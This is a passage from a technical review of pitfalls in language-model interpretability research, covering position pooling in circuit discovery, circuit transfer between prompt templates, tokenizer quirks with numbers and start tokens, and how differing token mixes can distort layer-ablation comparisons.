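Connection A has the strongest effects, but the plain sum ranks it last because its positive and negative effects cancel. The sum also ranks connection B, which has a weak effect everywhere, above C, which has a strong effect at one word. Haklay and colleagues call the first error cancellation and the second overestimation. Taking absolute values before summing prevents cancellation but not overestimation.

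To measure cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 small's connections in two ways on the task with John and Mary. One ranking added absolute scores over positions and prompts. The other added signed scores over the positions of each prompt before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared the first ranking with one based on the largest absolute score in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked connections in one list that were missing from the other. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three different subsets of the prompts.

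| Part of the ranking | Cancellation (%) | Control (%) | Overestimation (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

About one in six of the most important connections therefore depends on how the researcher pools positions, roughly four to five times as many as changing the prompts would replace. These figures come from one model and one task, and they show only that the rankings differ. Researchers would need to test the circuits themselves to show that positions should be kept separate.

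### Labelled spans

Haklay and colleagues' method keeps a separate score for each position and adds connections between positions, through which an attention head reads earlier words. They first tried it on the task with years, where every prompt has the same length in GPT-2 tokens. The resulting circuits matched the model about as well as circuits without positions, but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this difference comes from how connections are counted, because a circuit without positions has to include each connection at every position.

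For prompts of different lengths, they divide the text into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might have the label "subject". In another prompt, "Black Plague" has the same label, although it contains more tokens. The full list of labels, which they call a schema, must cover every token and keep the same order in all prompts. For each prompt $x$, the method scores the connections between individual tokens. It then adds up all the scores that run between the same two spans, and averages over the set of prompts $D$:

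$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e').$$

Here $e$ is a connection between two spans, and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections in prompt $x$ that belong to $e$. To test a circuit on prompt $x$, the method keeps the connections in $f_x(e)$ for each selected $e$ and switches off all other token-level connections.

The evaluation measured how often the circuit's top token matched the full model's. GPT-2 small was tested on the store sentences and the years, and Llama-3-8B on the store sentences and on questions about which of two professions a pronoun refers to. Circuits based on spans reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits without positions. Llama-3-8B was left out of the year task because its tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and its accuracy on the prompts was 0%.

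The choice of spans affects the result. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas and apply them to the prompts. When Claude was given information about which tokens most influenced the model under study, its schemas worked about as well as those written by people. Without that information, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, while the human schema separated the first two from the last two. The circuits found with Claude's schema were less accurate at small sizes, presumably because the task depends on the last two digits.

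Spans also have limits when words are split into several tokens. Sentences that name John first and sentences that name Mary first need separate schemas, because the order of the spans differs. The formula adds signed scores within a span, so opposite effects on two pieces of a name can still cancel, and a long span can still collect many small effects. The experiments didn't test spans on split names or professions. The names in the store sentences and all the professions were single tokens, and the length varied in other phrases, such as "had too many of them". The results support using spans to handle variable surroundings, but they don't show that a two-token name can share a span with a one-token name without distorting the circuit.

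### From one template to another

A perfectly aligned set of prompts usually comes from one template or a few, which raises the question of how far its results generalise. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name while keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants. They scored it by faithfulness,

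$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything switched to its activations on a corrupted prompt. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain. The table combines the results for three models.

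| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Transfer worked in both directions for only 43 of the 136 pairs, and for only 3 of the 21 store-sentence pairs. A result from one version of the store sentence is therefore weak evidence about another version, and even weaker evidence about indirect objects in general.

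*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports an even sharper division in GPT-2 small. The task was to choose a singular or plural verb after openings such as "The books on the table". Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from many templates and measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can list all the ways of wording the task.

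However, low overlap is weaker evidence than failed transfer. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiment, circuits with different connections performed the same function, and repeated searches on the same frequency band also gave different circuits. Rai and colleagues' data support this too. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither. Transfer tests can also mislead by overstating a circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, could raise its apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points.

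None of this work isolates the effect of token count. Rai and colleagues keep the length equal within each clean and corrupted pair, but between variants the number of tokens usually changes along with the wording or the number of items. Wu and colleagues' templates differ in both grammar and length. One comparison shows that circuits can differ even when the length stays the same. In the box task, the prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, then asks what is in one of the boxes. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes only one letter. Yet on Qwen2.5, the first box's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on the eighth box's prompts, and on Llama 3.1 neither box's circuit transferred to the other box's prompts.

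Measuring the effect of token count would require one template and two sets of names with similar frequency, one of whole names and one of split names. The researcher would find a circuit for each set and test it on the other. Mixing both kinds of name in one set would not answer the question, because the resulting circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on both kinds while combining two different mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box problems, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It did at least as well as the separate circuits on both tasks, although neither separate circuit worked on the other task.

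## Numbers, start tokens and other tokenizer irregularities

Rai and colleagues' addition problems used only numbers that Llama 3.1 encodes as one token. Tokenizers split longer numbers, but not all in the same places. Other irregularities are harder to notice, such as an invisible token at the start of a prompt or token IDs that change when a researcher saves a text and reloads it. Any of these irregularities can shift token positions or distort a logit difference without raising an error.

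### One sum under four schemes

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, list how 11 models or model families split numbers. GPT-3 and several others used ordinary BPE, which gave a number its own token only if it was frequent enough. For example, 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. PaLM, Llama 1 and 2 and Mistral used single digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. The list ends in early 2024. Among later models, Llama 3 also uses groups of up to three digits, while Qwen2.5 uses single digits. Many tokenizers also put the space before a number in a separate token, as they do with numeric answer labels.

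The table shows Singh and Strouse's example, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The last row is an invented example of a frequency-based split.

| Scheme | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 | 3 · 5 · 2 · 9 · 4 · 5 · 6 | 1 · 1 · 8 · 3 · 1 · 5 · 3 · 6 |
| Threes from the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| Threes from the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |
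| By frequency | 83 · 020 · 80 | 3529 · 456 | 118 · 31 · 536 |

This sum has three carries when worked by hand. If each digit is a separate token, all three carries cross a token boundary. If the digits are grouped from the left, only the carry from the thousands to the ten thousands crosses one, and if they are grouped from the right, none do. A researcher looking for an attention head that moves carries between positions might therefore find one in a model with single-digit tokens but not in another model, and wrongly conclude that the two models add in different ways.

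The scheme also determines where to read the logits. Suppose the wrong answer is 11731536. With single-digit tokens, it first differs from the correct answer at the third token. With digits grouped from the right, it first differs at the second token, and with digits grouped from the left, at the first. Comparing first-token logits therefore works only when digits are grouped from the left.

### Grouping direction and accuracy

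Singh and Strouse tested whether digit grouping affects accuracy in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They couldn't choose the tokens directly, so they put commas into the numbers, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. On 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

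The improvement likely comes from the grouping itself rather than from the familiarity of commas in large numbers or the extra tokens they give the model to compute with. GPT-3.5 did about as well with unusual separators such as "#", and extra tokens didn't help when the digits were still grouped from the left.

In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings if the answer had as many digits as the longer of the two numbers. If the answer was longer than both, accuracy fell to 8.25% when digits were grouped from the left. Nearly all the wrong answers in that case had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The worked sum suggests why. The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1183 with the carry, but the first answer token holds only three digits, so the 3 has to start the next token.

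Singh and Strouse take this regularity as a sign of a systematic procedure. They had access only to the models' outputs, so they couldn't look for the procedure inside the network. Both models are now old, and the gap was already smaller in the larger model.

In a patching experiment, the clean and corrupted prompts should split every number the same way. Changing 999 to 1000 adds a token whether the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits or groups of three. Singh and Strouse's separators are also useful for testing a proposed mechanism, because they change how one model's input digits are grouped without changing the sum. The separators add tokens of their own, so both prompts need them.

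### Why the first position is unusual

Many models expect a start token, a special token that opens every text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral use one, while Qwen and Pythia do not. The first token's activations are usually unlike those at any other position, whether or not it is a start token.

The reason is that attention averages vectors from the positions it reads, but the first position has no earlier ones to read, so its vector stays unmixed. Peng and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model in which all these vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to a common direction. If $p_i$ is the share of attention on position $i$, the expected squared length of the average $c$ is

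$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention share is 1 and the sum of squared shares is also 1. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens, that sum is only 1/16, and the weighted average of the value vectors is shorter. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at token index 64. The next MLP layers amplify this small difference into a very large vector at the first position, which points in nearly the same direction for every text. Many attention heads in later layers then direct most of their attention to that position, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

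Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They measured the share of heads that gave a position more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama 3.2 3B without a start token, only 0.1% of heads did so for position 16. When the researchers forced position 16 to attend only to itself, the share rose to 74%. The same intervention raised the share in all five models they tested, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

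Peng and colleagues removed the start token and found that it also has an effect of its own in some models. Loss in the table is the average negative log-probability of the next token on texts of up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Sink heads with start token (%) | Sink heads without (%) | Loss with | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3 | 79.5 | 3.22 | 3.32 |
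| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 2.44 | 2.39 |

Almost all the sink heads that the Llama models lost were in the first two layers. In later layers, the first ordinary word took over the start token's role. Mistral's sink disappeared, and its predictions improved slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training in which later positions could no longer see the start of a long text, but didn't test that explanation separately.

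Omitting the start token can therefore change the results of an experiment on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". In a Llama model, "Paris" would then have the extreme activations, and the model may lose some information about the word. The average activation size over the prompt would also mostly reflect that position.

### Adding the start token once

Libraries differ in whether they add a start token. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the source code of a popular interpretability library, documents a setting called `prepend_bos`, where BOS stands for "beginning of sequence". The library uses the first of these values that exists:

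1. the value that the researcher passes explicitly;
2. a default for the particular model, such as False for the BLOOM models;
3. the general default, True.

The library's general default is to add a start token, even for models trained without one, because their attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. If the tokenizer has no start token, the library uses the end-of-text token instead. The setting affects only text input, so a list of token IDs goes into the model unchanged. A researcher who passes text in one run and token IDs from another program in the next may therefore have a start token in only one of the runs.

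Adding a start token shifts every later position by one. In "When John and Mary went to the store", " Mary" is at position 4 without a start token and at position 5 with one. A researcher who looks up the position without the start token and then patches a run that has one will patch " and" instead of " Mary". The documentation warns that off-by-one position errors usually come from the start-token setting.

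A prompt can also get two start tokens, for example if a chat template already contains one and the tokenizer adds another. Peng and colleagues' measurements suggest this does little harm to average predictions. A second copy raised the loss by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.05 in Llama 3.2 1B, though eight copies raised it by 0.27 and 0.70. The bigger problem is that the extra token shifts every later token by one position. There may also be two positions with extreme activations, since Kiya and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 3B that repeated tokens at the start of a text all had extreme activations until a different token appeared.

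Printing the first few token IDs of the exact input reveals both mistakes. The check is worth repeating after changing library versions. TransformerLens now recommends a newer interface, TransformerBridge, and treats the one described here as legacy.

### Pieces encoded separately

Researchers often build a prompt from a template by encoding the parts separately and joining the lists of IDs. The joined list may differ from the IDs produced by encoding the whole text at once. Guidance's *Token healing* gives an example from GPT-2, which encodes ":" as token 25 but "://" as token 1378. If a web address is cut after the colon, the joined list has token 25 where the full address would normally have 1378. Because of this partial token problem, GPT-2 tends to continue with a space instead of the slashes.

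Some tokenizers, including Llama 2's, add a space before any string they encode. This is harmless if the string is a whole word that follows a space in the prompt. But if a researcher encodes "believable" separately to put it after "un", the result is the tokens for " believable", and the joined text reads "un believable". According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*, Llama's tokenizer can also encode a text differently when the start token is written into the string than when the tokenizer adds it automatically. TransformerLens therefore loads tokenizers with the automatic option switched on.

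Encoding a prompt in pieces can also put start tokens in the middle of it. Cerebras, a maker of AI hardware, turns off the automatic start token in its data-preparation code because the code splits texts into chunks and re-encodes each one. TransformerLens likewise recommends setting `prepend_bos` to False for any fragment.

Filling in the template as text and encoding it once is safer than encoding the pieces separately and joining their token IDs. If the experiment requires separate pieces, the researcher can decode the joined IDs, encode the resulting text, and check that the IDs match.

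### IDs that change when text is saved

The same check is necessary for model-generated text. Suppose a model writes "unbelievable" as three tokens, but the tokenizer encodes the word as one. If the researcher saves only the text and encodes it again to record activations, every later token moves two positions earlier. Saving the generated token IDs avoids this shift.

For their word-replacement test, Ayoobi and colleagues put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and ran over 11,000 trials on models from four families. They sorted the cases in which the same word came back in different tokens into eight types:

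- a change between the forms with and without a leading space;
- a leading space split off as its own token, or a separate space added to a word;
- a line break in place of the space;
- a common word split into pieces;
- a name split at different points;
- a prefix split off, as in "re" and "paid";
- an acronym split, as in "H" and "IV";
- a plural or possessive "s" split off.

For Gemma 3 4B, about 78% of these cases kept the same number of tokens, 19.7% had more and 2.3% had fewer. Encoding the text again would therefore shift later positions in about a fifth of them. The first three types don't always leave the text identical. For example, " February" and "February" match only if the comparison ignores spacing.

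Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models treat a change of tokens as a change of word. Many cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model copies the word and drops the brackets around it. This changes the word's ID because a word right after an opening bracket has no leading space, while the same word in running text has one. When the researchers blocked the IDs involved, such cases fell to about 0 to 5% of outputs. This doesn't settle the question, because blocking a copied word forces the model to write something else, whatever the reason for the copying.

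Some vocabulary entries fail the decode-and-encode check even when tested alone. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call a token unreachable if decoding it and encoding the result gives a different ID. StableLM2's developers reused the cl100k vocabulary but made the tokenizer split all numbers into single digits, so no text can produce the multi-digit tokens that remain in the vocabulary. A researcher who looked up "123" directly in the vocabulary would find an ID and a logit for a token that the model never learned to use.

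### Rarely trained tokens as wrong answers

Reachable tokens can also be almost untrained. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different data, so a string that was frequent in the tokenizer's data may hardly occur in the model's. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data, but not in GPT-2 itself.

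Tokens that are never the right prediction make bad foils, the wrong answers in a logit difference, because every training step pushes their logits down until they are very negative in any context. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 12, an ordinary foil has 9 and a foil that is never the right prediction has −15. The differences are 3 and 27. If a patch lowers the right answer's logit to 9, the first difference falls to zero, which correctly shows that the model no longer prefers the answer, but the second falls only 11%, to 24.

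Using an untrained token as the foil also makes the logit difference measure the wrong direction. Land and Bartolo argue that the output vectors of untrained tokens move in a similar direction during training. The logit difference therefore partly measures how strongly the activation suppresses unused tokens in general, and a component that contributes to this suppression will seem to support the right answer on every prompt.

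They use this shared direction to find suspicious tokens. If $\bar u$ is the average output vector of tokens known to be unused, the distance of token $i$ is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot \bar u}{\|u_i\|\,\|\bar u\|},$$

and a small distance suggests too little training. For models with separate input vectors, the length of a token's input vector usually works as well, because those of unseen tokens tend to shrink towards zero or stay near a low starting value. Land and Bartolo then took the most suspicious 2% and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%. On OLMo, whose training data are public, both measures closely followed how often each token had occurred. Testing the top 2% found 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested the whole vocabulary.

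The number of confirmed tokens was 10 for GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model share a training dataset, 67 for GPT-2 XL, 200 for GPT-J, 556 for Llama 3 8B and 2,450 for Qwen1.5 32B. Such tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Common words and names chosen by hand are unlikely to be affected. But if a program draws 100 foils at random from the vocabulary, the chance of including at least one such token is about 10% when they make up 0.1% of the vocabulary and 63% when they make up 1%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so a researcher who draws foils automatically should calculate the distances for the model under study and exclude the lowest-ranked tokens before measuring anything.

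## Averaging over texts with different mixes of tokens

In the store sentence, the researcher chooses which token to score. Other experiments run a model on ordinary texts, score its prediction at every position and report the average. The correct token at each position is called the target token, and some texts have far more spaces or numbers among their target tokens than others.

Suppose an intervention costs a model 0.50 in accuracy on spaces and 0.05 on words, and that these losses are the same in two corpora (collections of texts). Spaces make up 8% of the target tokens in one corpus and 2.5% in the other. The average losses are

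$$0.08 \times 0.50 + 0.92 \times 0.05 = 0.086, \qquad 0.025 \times 0.50 + 0.975 \times 0.05 = 0.061.$$

The intervention seems to do 40% more damage in the first corpus, although it affects each type of token identically in both. Repeating the experiment on other models won't reveal the mistake if their tokenizers produce similar shares of spaces. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) discusses a more extreme case, Simpson's reversal, in which one method is better than another in every group but worse overall.

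### Early and late layers on two corpora

Interpretability researchers often compare corpora to find out which layers a task depends on. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed single layers from models in two families. The most damaging removals cut accuracy by 60 to 80% on mathematics but only 10 to 30% on TriviaQA, and the paper concludes that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing layers also hurt performance across more of the network on a mathematics test than on HellaSwag. Both papers score answers to questions. A version of the test that needs less compute scores every next token in ordinary text, but the mix of target tokens can then determine the result.

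Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined such a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They perturbed either the first third of a model's layers or the last third. They replaced each layer's output $h$ with $0.8h + 0.2\bar h$, where $\bar h$ is the layer's average output at that position over the corpus. The damage $D$ is the resulting drop in accuracy. With $E$ and $L$ for early and late layers, and $G$ and $W$ for the two corpora, their measure is a difference of differences:

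$$\text{CAI} = [D_E(G) - D_E(W)] - [D_L(G) - D_L(W)].$$

A positive contextual ablation interaction (CAI) means that perturbing early layers does more extra damage on GSM8K than perturbing late layers does. A researcher could take this as a sign that mathematics depends especially on early layers. If the intervention in the opening example acts on early layers, and perturbing late layers does 0.05 damage on every token in both corpora, the CAI is 0.025, entirely because the corpora have different shares of spaces.

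Li and colleagues scored the model by comparing its most probable next token with the token three positions ahead. If a solution contains "The answer is 9" and the model has read up to "The", the usual target would be " answer". Here the target is the space after "is", because the tokenizers encode the space before a number as a separate token. An undisturbed model's correct prediction of " answer" therefore counts as an error, while a disturbed model's prediction of a space counts as correct.

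The CAI was positive in all five models they tested: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Hermes 3, a further-trained Llama 3.1 8B. They then sorted the target tokens into five types and calculated the CAI for each type in three of the models. Function words came from a fixed list of 106, and tokens that didn't fit any other type counted as content words. A leading space did not change a word's type, so tokens counted as whitespace only if they consisted entirely of spaces, tabs or line breaks.

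| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (pooled) | +0.0253 | +0.0428 | +0.0421 |
| Whitespace | +0.5181 | +0.8215 | +0.7155 |
| Content words | −0.0077 | −0.0076 | −0.0019 |
| Numbers | −0.0181 | −0.0055 | −0.0246 |
| Punctuation | −0.0981 | −0.1975 | −0.0350 |
| Function words | −0.0257 | −0.0138 | −0.0154 |
| All except whitespace | −0.0247 | −0.0330 | −0.0131 |

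Only whitespace has a positive value, and leaving it out turns the average negative in all three models. The 95% intervals for the last row are all below zero. Whitespace made up 8.1% of Qwen's target tokens in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext, so a small share of positions determined the sign of the average.

### Why the model predicted spaces

The positive value came from the late layers, where perturbation raised accuracy. The models matched about 2% of the whitespace targets in GSM8K without a perturbation, and between 79 and 95% with the late layers perturbed. The formula subtracts late damage, and a rise in accuracy counts as negative damage, so the rise makes the CAI larger. For Qwen, the late layers contributed +0.6194 to the whitespace value and the early layers contributed −0.1013. It would therefore be wrong to read the pooled result as damage from disturbing early layers.

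The perturbed models predicted spaces more often but had not become better at anticipating them. With its late layers perturbed, Qwen's top prediction was a single space at 70% of all positions in GSM8K, and it predicted whitespace just as often where the target was something else. A single space was the top prediction at 91% of positions for Llama and 73% for Gemma. Before the perturbation, all whitespace together was the top prediction at 9 to 10% of positions. Blending moves every activation towards the corpus average, and the models then predict a common continuation. In GSM8K this is a space, which is also the most frequent target. In Wikitext it is usually a comma or " and", so the same perturbation improves predictions of spaces only a little there.

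Qwen's CAI was still +0.457 on whitespace at least 17 tokens away from the final answer, so the stock phrase "The answer is" does not explain the result. When Li and colleagues counted every token with a leading space as whitespace, the whitespace value shrank by a factor of about eight but was still the largest of any token type.

### Separating the mixture from the effects

The pooled CAI can differ from zero for two reasons. The perturbation may affect the same type of token differently in the two corpora, or the corpora may contain the types in different proportions. Let $\pi_G(\tau)$ and $\pi_W(\tau)$ be the shares of type $\tau$ in each corpus, and let $\Delta_G(\tau)$ and $\Delta_W(\tau)$ be early damage minus late damage on that type. If every token has equal weight, then

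$$\text{CAI} = \sum_\tau \pi_G(\tau)\,\Delta_G(\tau) - \sum_\tau \pi_W(\tau)\,\Delta_W(\tau).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_\tau \pi_G(\tau)\,\Delta_W(\tau)$ gives

$$\text{CAI} = \underbrace{\sum_\tau \pi_G(\tau)\,[\Delta_G(\tau) - \Delta_W(\tau)]}_{\text{within-type effects}} + \underbrace{\sum_\tau [\pi_G(\tau) - \pi_W(\tau)]\,\Delta_W(\tau)}_{\text{mixture shift}}.$$

In the opening example, the within-type effects are zero because, for each type, the perturbation has the same effect in both corpora. The mixture shift is $0.055 \times 0.45 \approx 0.025$, which is the whole CAI.

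By contrast, Li and colleagues' result for Qwen came mostly from within-type effects, which were +0.0207, while the mixture shift was +0.0057. A further −0.0011 arose because they averaged accuracy within each text before averaging over texts, which gives tokens in short texts more weight. In Llama and Gemma, the mixture shift was slightly negative. The perturbation affected spaces differently in the two corpora, so the pooled CAI is not simply an artefact of unequal proportions, although the proportions do determine how much weight the large whitespace value receives.

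To examine this weighting, Li and colleagues applied one mixture $q$ to both corpora:

$$M(q) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,[\Delta_G(\tau) - \Delta_W(\tau)].$$

This matched-mixture summary has no mixture shift, but somebody has to choose $q$, and the choice can change the sign:

| Mixture applied to both corpora | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.0207 | +0.0513 | +0.0454 |
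| Both corpora combined | +0.0039 | +0.0182 | +0.0257 |
| Wikitext | −0.0121 | −0.0116 | +0.0074 |

The Wikitext mixture reverses the sign of the pooled value in Qwen and Llama but not in Gemma. From the values by type, we estimate that Qwen's pooled value is positive when whitespace makes up more than about 4.5% of the mixture. Gemma's threshold is lower, at about 2%, because its other token types have weaker negative values. Wikitext is 2.7% whitespace under Gemma's tokenizer, so Gemma's pooled value stays positive. Matching the mixture is therefore not enough by itself to determine whether an effect extends beyond spaces. Leaving whitespace out tests this more directly. Li and colleagues treat that as the decisive check here, and the result is the same in all three models.

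### Scoring the ordinary next token

Few researchers would score a next-token prediction against the token three positions ahead, so it matters whether the result holds when the target is the next token. With that target and the same perturbation, the whitespace CAI was +0.208 in Llama and +0.231 in Gemma but −0.149 in Qwen. Results were more consistent when Li and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the target token's logit minus the highest competing logit. The whitespace CAI was then positive in all three models at both distances, between 1.2 and 3.4 logits.

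The type of perturbation also matters. Blending activations towards those of another text from the same corpus, instead of towards the corpus average, nearly eliminated the whitespace CAI three tokens ahead, leaving values between −0.013 and +0.014. The large whitespace effect therefore depends on the particular combination of perturbation and scoring, and a study that uses another combination might not find it.

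That second perturbation revealed a different problem at the ordinary distance. The CAI for content words was small but positive, from +0.0086 to +0.0148, in five models, including OLMo 2 and Qwen3. Although this result concerns real words and the usual target, differences in initial accuracy make it hard to interpret as evidence for early mathematical layers. Before any perturbation, Qwen2.5 correctly predicted 88% of the content words in GSM8K and only 39% in Wikitext, so it had a larger share of correct predictions to lose in GSM8K.

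Suppose that in both corpora, a perturbation destroys 93% of the correct predictions when it acts on early layers and 89% when it acts on late ones. These rates are within the ranges Li and colleagues measured. Early damage then exceeds late damage by $0.04 \times 0.88 = 0.035$ in GSM8K and by $0.04 \times 0.39 = 0.016$ in Wikitext. The CAI is about +0.02, even though the layers have the same relative importance in both corpora.

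They therefore separated the words that each undisturbed model had predicted correctly from the rest, and weighted both groups by their Wikitext shares. The values fell to between −0.0028 and +0.0031, and every interval included zero. This is good evidence that the content-word result mostly reflects how predictable the words were, but predictability may not explain all of it. When they instead matched words by the presence of a leading space and by earlier appearance in the text, a smaller positive value remained, with an interval above zero in four of the five models. Some effects on numbers also remained after the split by correctness.

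### A screen that needs only the tokenizer

Calculating the CAI by type takes three runs of the model on every text, but counting target tokens takes none. Li and colleagues propose a screen based on such counts, averaged over the tokenizers of the three main models. It labels a pair of corpora as high risk if all of these hold:

- the first corpus has a whitespace share at least 4.5 percentage points higher;
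- its tokens are shorter by at least 0.5 characters on average;
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two mixtures of types, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at least 0.01.

A pair is low risk if the whitespace shares differ by no more than 2 points and the average token lengths by no more than 0.35 characters. Prose pairs with a moderate gap in either quantity are labeled medium. A pair that includes source code is labeled "boundary" if the code has a much higher share of whitespace than the other corpus, or if its whitespace is largely line breaks and indentation, because such whitespace is part of the code's structure. All other pairs are ambiguous. The screen makes no prediction for boundary or ambiguous pairs.

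To test the labels, they needed a number for how strongly each result depended on whitespace. They took the whitespace CAI minus the content-word CAI in the main experiment, then subtracted the same gap from the second perturbation at the ordinary distance, where both values are usually small. A high-risk pair should score at least 0.35, with whitespace as the main source, and a low-risk pair should stay within 0.20 of zero. They assigned the labels before perturbing any model on these pairs:

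| Corpora | Label | Whitespace gap (points) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and TinyStories | High | +7.4 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K and FACTOR-News | High | +6.2 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD and AG News | Low | +0.8 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| AG News and Wikitext | Low | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| StrategyQA and FACTOR-News | Low | −0.7 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
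| Code and its documentation | Boundary | +14.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| TinyStories and AG News | Ambiguous | −2.0 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.03 |

All 15 scored results fell in the predicted range, but this is weaker evidence for the screen than it seems. Both high-risk pairs contain GSM8K, as did the high-risk pair that Li and colleagues used to set the thresholds, so the screen has flagged the same unusual corpus three times. No new pair tested the medium label. The ambiguous pair narrowly missed the low label, with a whitespace gap of 2.02 points against a limit of 2. If the limit had been slightly higher, Qwen's score of −0.36 would have counted as a failure.

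A low-risk label does not mean that the pooled CAI will be near zero. On SQuAD and AG News, Qwen's pooled value was +0.0245, almost the same as on GSM8K and Wikitext, but it hardly changed when whitespace was left out. Llama and Gemma showed no such effect on that pair. Across the high- and medium-risk pairs, including those used to develop the screen, all 14 positive pooled values became negative without whitespace, compared with only 2 of the 10 positive values on other pairs. The screen seems useful for deciding where to look first, but interpreting an effect still requires the values by token type.

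### How widely the problem applies

The perturbation was also milder than removing a layer entirely, as many studies of layer importance do, so the results don't show what happens in that case. Li and colleagues replaced between 5 and 40% of each layer's output, using five strengths. The whitespace CAI was clearly positive in every model from 10% upwards, while the CAI for all other tokens was never clearly positive. At 5%, the pooled effect was absent in Qwen and Gemma.

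Li and colleagues' work is a single new preprint without public code or result files, and it doesn't show that any published conclusion is wrong. They tested their own measure on FACTOR-News, StrategyQA and GSM8K, which come from the evaluation of DoLa, a method that contrasts early and late layers to make a model's answers more factual. They did not test DoLa itself. Experiments with a fixed answer, such as " Paris" after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, are much less exposed to differences in the mix of tokens because the researcher has already chosen the target token.

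Researchers also don't know where a model performs a given computation on natural corpora, so the experiments can't show whether the corrected measure would detect a real difference in depth. Bayat Makou and colleagues handled this better in their work on token frequency. They trained small models on an artificial task with two rules and confirmed, by directly removing components, that the rules relied on different ones. Their circuit comparison detected this difference, so it is more convincing when the same comparison finds no separate mechanisms for frequent and rare tokens.

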